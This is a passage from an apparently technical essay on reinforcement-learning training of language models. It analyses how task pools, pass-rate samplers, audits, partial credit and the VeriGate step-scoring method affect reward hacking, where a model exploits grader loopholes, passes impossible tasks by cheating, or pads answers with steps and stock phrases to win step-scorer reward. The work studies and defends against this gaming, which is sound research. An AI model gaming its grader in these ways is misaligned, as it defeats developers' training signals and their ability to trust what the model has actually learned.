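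Adding fresh medium tasks lowers the ratio from 7.2 to 2.1 but more than triples the exploit gain. Which figure matters more depends on why a model starts to cheat. If honest learning and exploits compete for influence over the same parameters, the lower ratio should help. If a rare exploit grows mainly on tasks where honest attempts usually fail, 60 more tasks with a solve rate of 10% will give it more opportunities to grow. The experiments support both mechanisms, so the ratio alone could make adding medium tasks look safer than it is.

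Fresh easy tasks are better on both measures because they give the same honest gain and 24 fewer points of exploit gain. The monitor from the earlier example, which cancels the reward for half of successful exploits, would reduce the exploit gain to 4.5 with fresh easy tasks, but only to 25.5 with fresh medium tasks. Those are about a seventh and four fifths of the honest gain, respectively.

The benefit of either replacement is temporary. Once the model has learned the fresh medium tasks as well as it knows the old ones, the honest gain is 4.5, the exploit gain is 40.5 and the ratio is 9, which is worse than if the developer had kept the original pool. Once it has learned the fresh easy tasks, the ratio returns to 7.2. If the fresh tasks are so similar to the old ones that the model can already do them, these values apply from the start. A developer who relies on new tasks therefore has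 to keep adding tasks the model can't already do.

### What easier work costs

Both kinds of fresh task offer 30 points of honest gain, but those points may not be equally valuable. If the developer wants the model to do medium tasks, practice on easy ones helps only as far as the skills carry over.

The benefit of random sampling varied by model in Mordig and colleagues' experiments. They trained on arithmetic problems of one to five steps and tested on longer ones. On problems with at least 11 steps, random sampling raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy from 44% to 87%, but Qwen3-1.7B's only from 69% to 75%. Easy tasks can also prevent a model from learning harder skills. Parashar and colleagues attribute the cosine schedule's failure on Blocksworld to too much exposure to easy tasks, and the Gaussian setting that worked best there moved on from them quickly.

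The drawback of easier tasks is clearest when the grader is sound, which is also when a developer has the least safety reason to choose them. When the grader has a loophole, training on easier tasks can even leave the model slightly better at programming, as it did in Wong and colleagues' runs.

### How a pass-rate sampler drifts towards exploits

Prime Intellect found that a hidden bonus spread most slowly when the visible task was moderately difficult. A sampler that targets a 50% pass rate could help by keeping every task in that range. But it relies on the grader's verdicts, so it treats a task that the model games half the time the same as one that the model solves half the time.

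A narrow filter offers some protection while an exploit is rare. Suppose the exploit makes an impossible task pass in 10% of attempts. With Bae and colleagues' limits of 30% and 70%, the task enters the batch only if between 5 and 11 of 16 attempts pass. That happens about 1.7% of the time, compared with 81% under dynamic sampling.

The model's use of the exploit can still grow on medium tasks, which enter the batch because the model often solves them honestly. If the exploit then spreads to the impossible tasks, the filter starts to select those too. Suppose that late in the run, the model uses the exploit in half of its attempts on every task. The table shows what the sampler would choose from one pass through the pool, with 16 attempts at each task, using either the graded pass rate or an audited rate that counts only honest solutions.

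| Tasks | Graded pass rate | Tasks kept by graded rate | Audited rate | Tasks kept by audited rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 easy | 94% | 0 | 49% | 55 |
| 30 medium | 72.5% | 14 | 27.5% | 14 |
| 10 impossible | 45% | 9 | 0% | 0 |

When the filter uses graded rates, the impossible tasks make up a tenth of the pool but about 40% of the batch. The filter drops many medium tasks because cheating has made them look too easy, while the impossible tasks have moved into the range it selects, where group updates are also largest.

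Choosing training tasks by audited pass rates, which don't count exploits, would exclude the impossible tasks at every stage. It would also bring back most of the easy tasks, because they look only half-solved by that measure. The exploit passes slightly less often than honest work on those tasks, so training on them would discourage it a little.

Applying the audit only to task selection would not be enough. It would also have to cancel the reward for the exploits it finds, because otherwise the exploit would still earn more than honest work on medium tasks. Audited solve rates can also mislead, because we can't tell from an attempt that cheats whether the model could have solved the task. Here the medium tasks appear to have a solve rate of 27.5%, although the model solves them 55% of the time when it tries honestly.

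A developer could check a sample of responses instead of all of them. If half of a task's accepted responses are exploits, checking four at random finds at least one exploit about 94% of the time. An audit that sampled rarely would still miss exploits in their early stages, but a narrow filter usually leaves out the tasks where exploits are at that stage.

Another option is to measure difficulty with models that are not in training. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) describes a filter that gives a weaker and a stronger model 16 attempts each and treats the gap between their pass rates as a sign of how much a task can teach. These rates stay the same when the model in training learns an exploit. But a large gap could also mean that the stronger model found an exploit that the weaker one missed, and the filter would then rate the task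 as especially useful for training.

Fixed ratings also become outdated as the model learns. On their smaller model, with limits of 20% and 80%, Bae and colleagues found an average accuracy of 28.4% when they selected problems before training with an outside model, and 29.8% when they selected them during training with the model's own pass rate. If that difference holds up, selecting problems during training would protect against drift with little or no loss of accuracy.

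### Partial credit on hard tasks

Developers can also give failed attempts partial credit, such as for each test a program passes, without changing the tasks. This can help most when only part of a task is broken. Suppose a task has ten tests and one contradicts the description. Under all-or-nothing scoring, a program that follows the description scores 0, while an exploit that works 90% of the time scores 0.9 on average. With partial credit, the program that follows the description also scores 0.9, so the exploit has no advantage.

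On a task that is simply hard, the effect of partial credit depends on how GRPO rescales the rewards. Suppose one exploit earns 1 point and 15 honest attempts each earn 0.4. The exploit's advantage is 3.9, the same as if the honest attempts had earned nothing. If the honest scores instead vary around 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the exploit's advantage falls to about 2.3. Partial credit therefore reduces an exploit's advantage only when better honest attempts earn more than worse ones. Even then, the exploit scores highest, as it did in Wong and colleagues' experiment with partial credit.

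Partial credit can also be gamed. A program that returns the same answer to every input may pass a few tests by luck, and on a hard task it can score higher than an honest attempt with a small bug.

### Grading each step when every answer fails

A more elaborate form of partial credit uses a process reward model, a second model that scores each step of a solution. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses one only when the main grader gives no signal. If some of the eight responses to a mathematics problem are correct, training proceeds as in ordinary GRPO, but if all eight fail, training uses the step scores instead.

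Each step's total is then the sum of its own score and all later scores. If three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, their totals are 1.8, 0.9 and 0.1. GRPO then applies its usual rescaling to the totals for all steps in the group, which gives each step its own advantage. A step gains credit if the work that follows it is better than usual for that problem.

The researchers compared VeriGate with several alternatives, including one that rewards the whole response with the product of its step scores. The table shows a 1.5-billion-parameter model's published scores, averaged across six mathematics benchmarks.

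| Training reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct answers only, GRPO | 24.8% |
| Correct answers only, Dr. GRPO | 26.6% |
| Product of step scores, on every problem | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, only when all answers fail | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step credit, on every problem | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

Most of the benefit seems to come from limiting when the step scores apply. Even the crude product did well with that limit, and without it VeriGate's own step credit did worse than plain GRPO. The paper's reported gains of about 20% for this model and 12% for a seven-billion-parameter model are averages of relative improvements. Average accuracy rose by 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points, respectively. About 70% of the smaller model's gain came from one benchmark, AMC.

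Models can also game the step scorer. Agrawal and colleagues trained models on problems that the starting model had failed to solve even after an initial round of GRPO. When the reward was only the product of the step scores, it rose quickly, but the share of correct answers barely changed. Wrong answers with high scores tended to be longer, with more steps and more stock phrases.

VeriGate's responses showed less of this. The scorer used in training gave them an average of 0.20, compared with 0.51 for responses from models trained on the product. A different scorer, not used in training, scored VeriGate's responses higher, at 0.14 to 0.03. Step-by-step grading therefore reduced gaming of the scorer on the hardest problems, but it didn't produce more correct answers. The models answered 1.6% of the problems correctly with VeriGate and 1.7% with the product.

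Agrawal and colleagues also prove that VeriGate ignores any change that raises or rescales all the step totals for a problem equally. This does not cover a stylistic trick that adds the same amount to every step's score, because the totals for early steps in long responses include that bonus many times. Padding could increase the reward even without such a trick. If every step scores 0.5, the first step's total is 2 in a four-step solution and 4 in an eight-step solution. The researchers' comparison of response lengths concerns models trained on the product, so it does not show whether VeriGate encourages padding.

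On an impossible task, honest answers always fail, so VeriGate would keep training the model to get higher scores from the step scorer. That could be harmless if the scorer rewards sound reasoning, but there would be no correct answers to reveal its mistakes. Once one response exploits the main grader, the group contains a pass and VeriGate returns to ordinary GRPO. In a group of eight, that response would receive an advantage of about 2.6, the same as it would without the step scorer.
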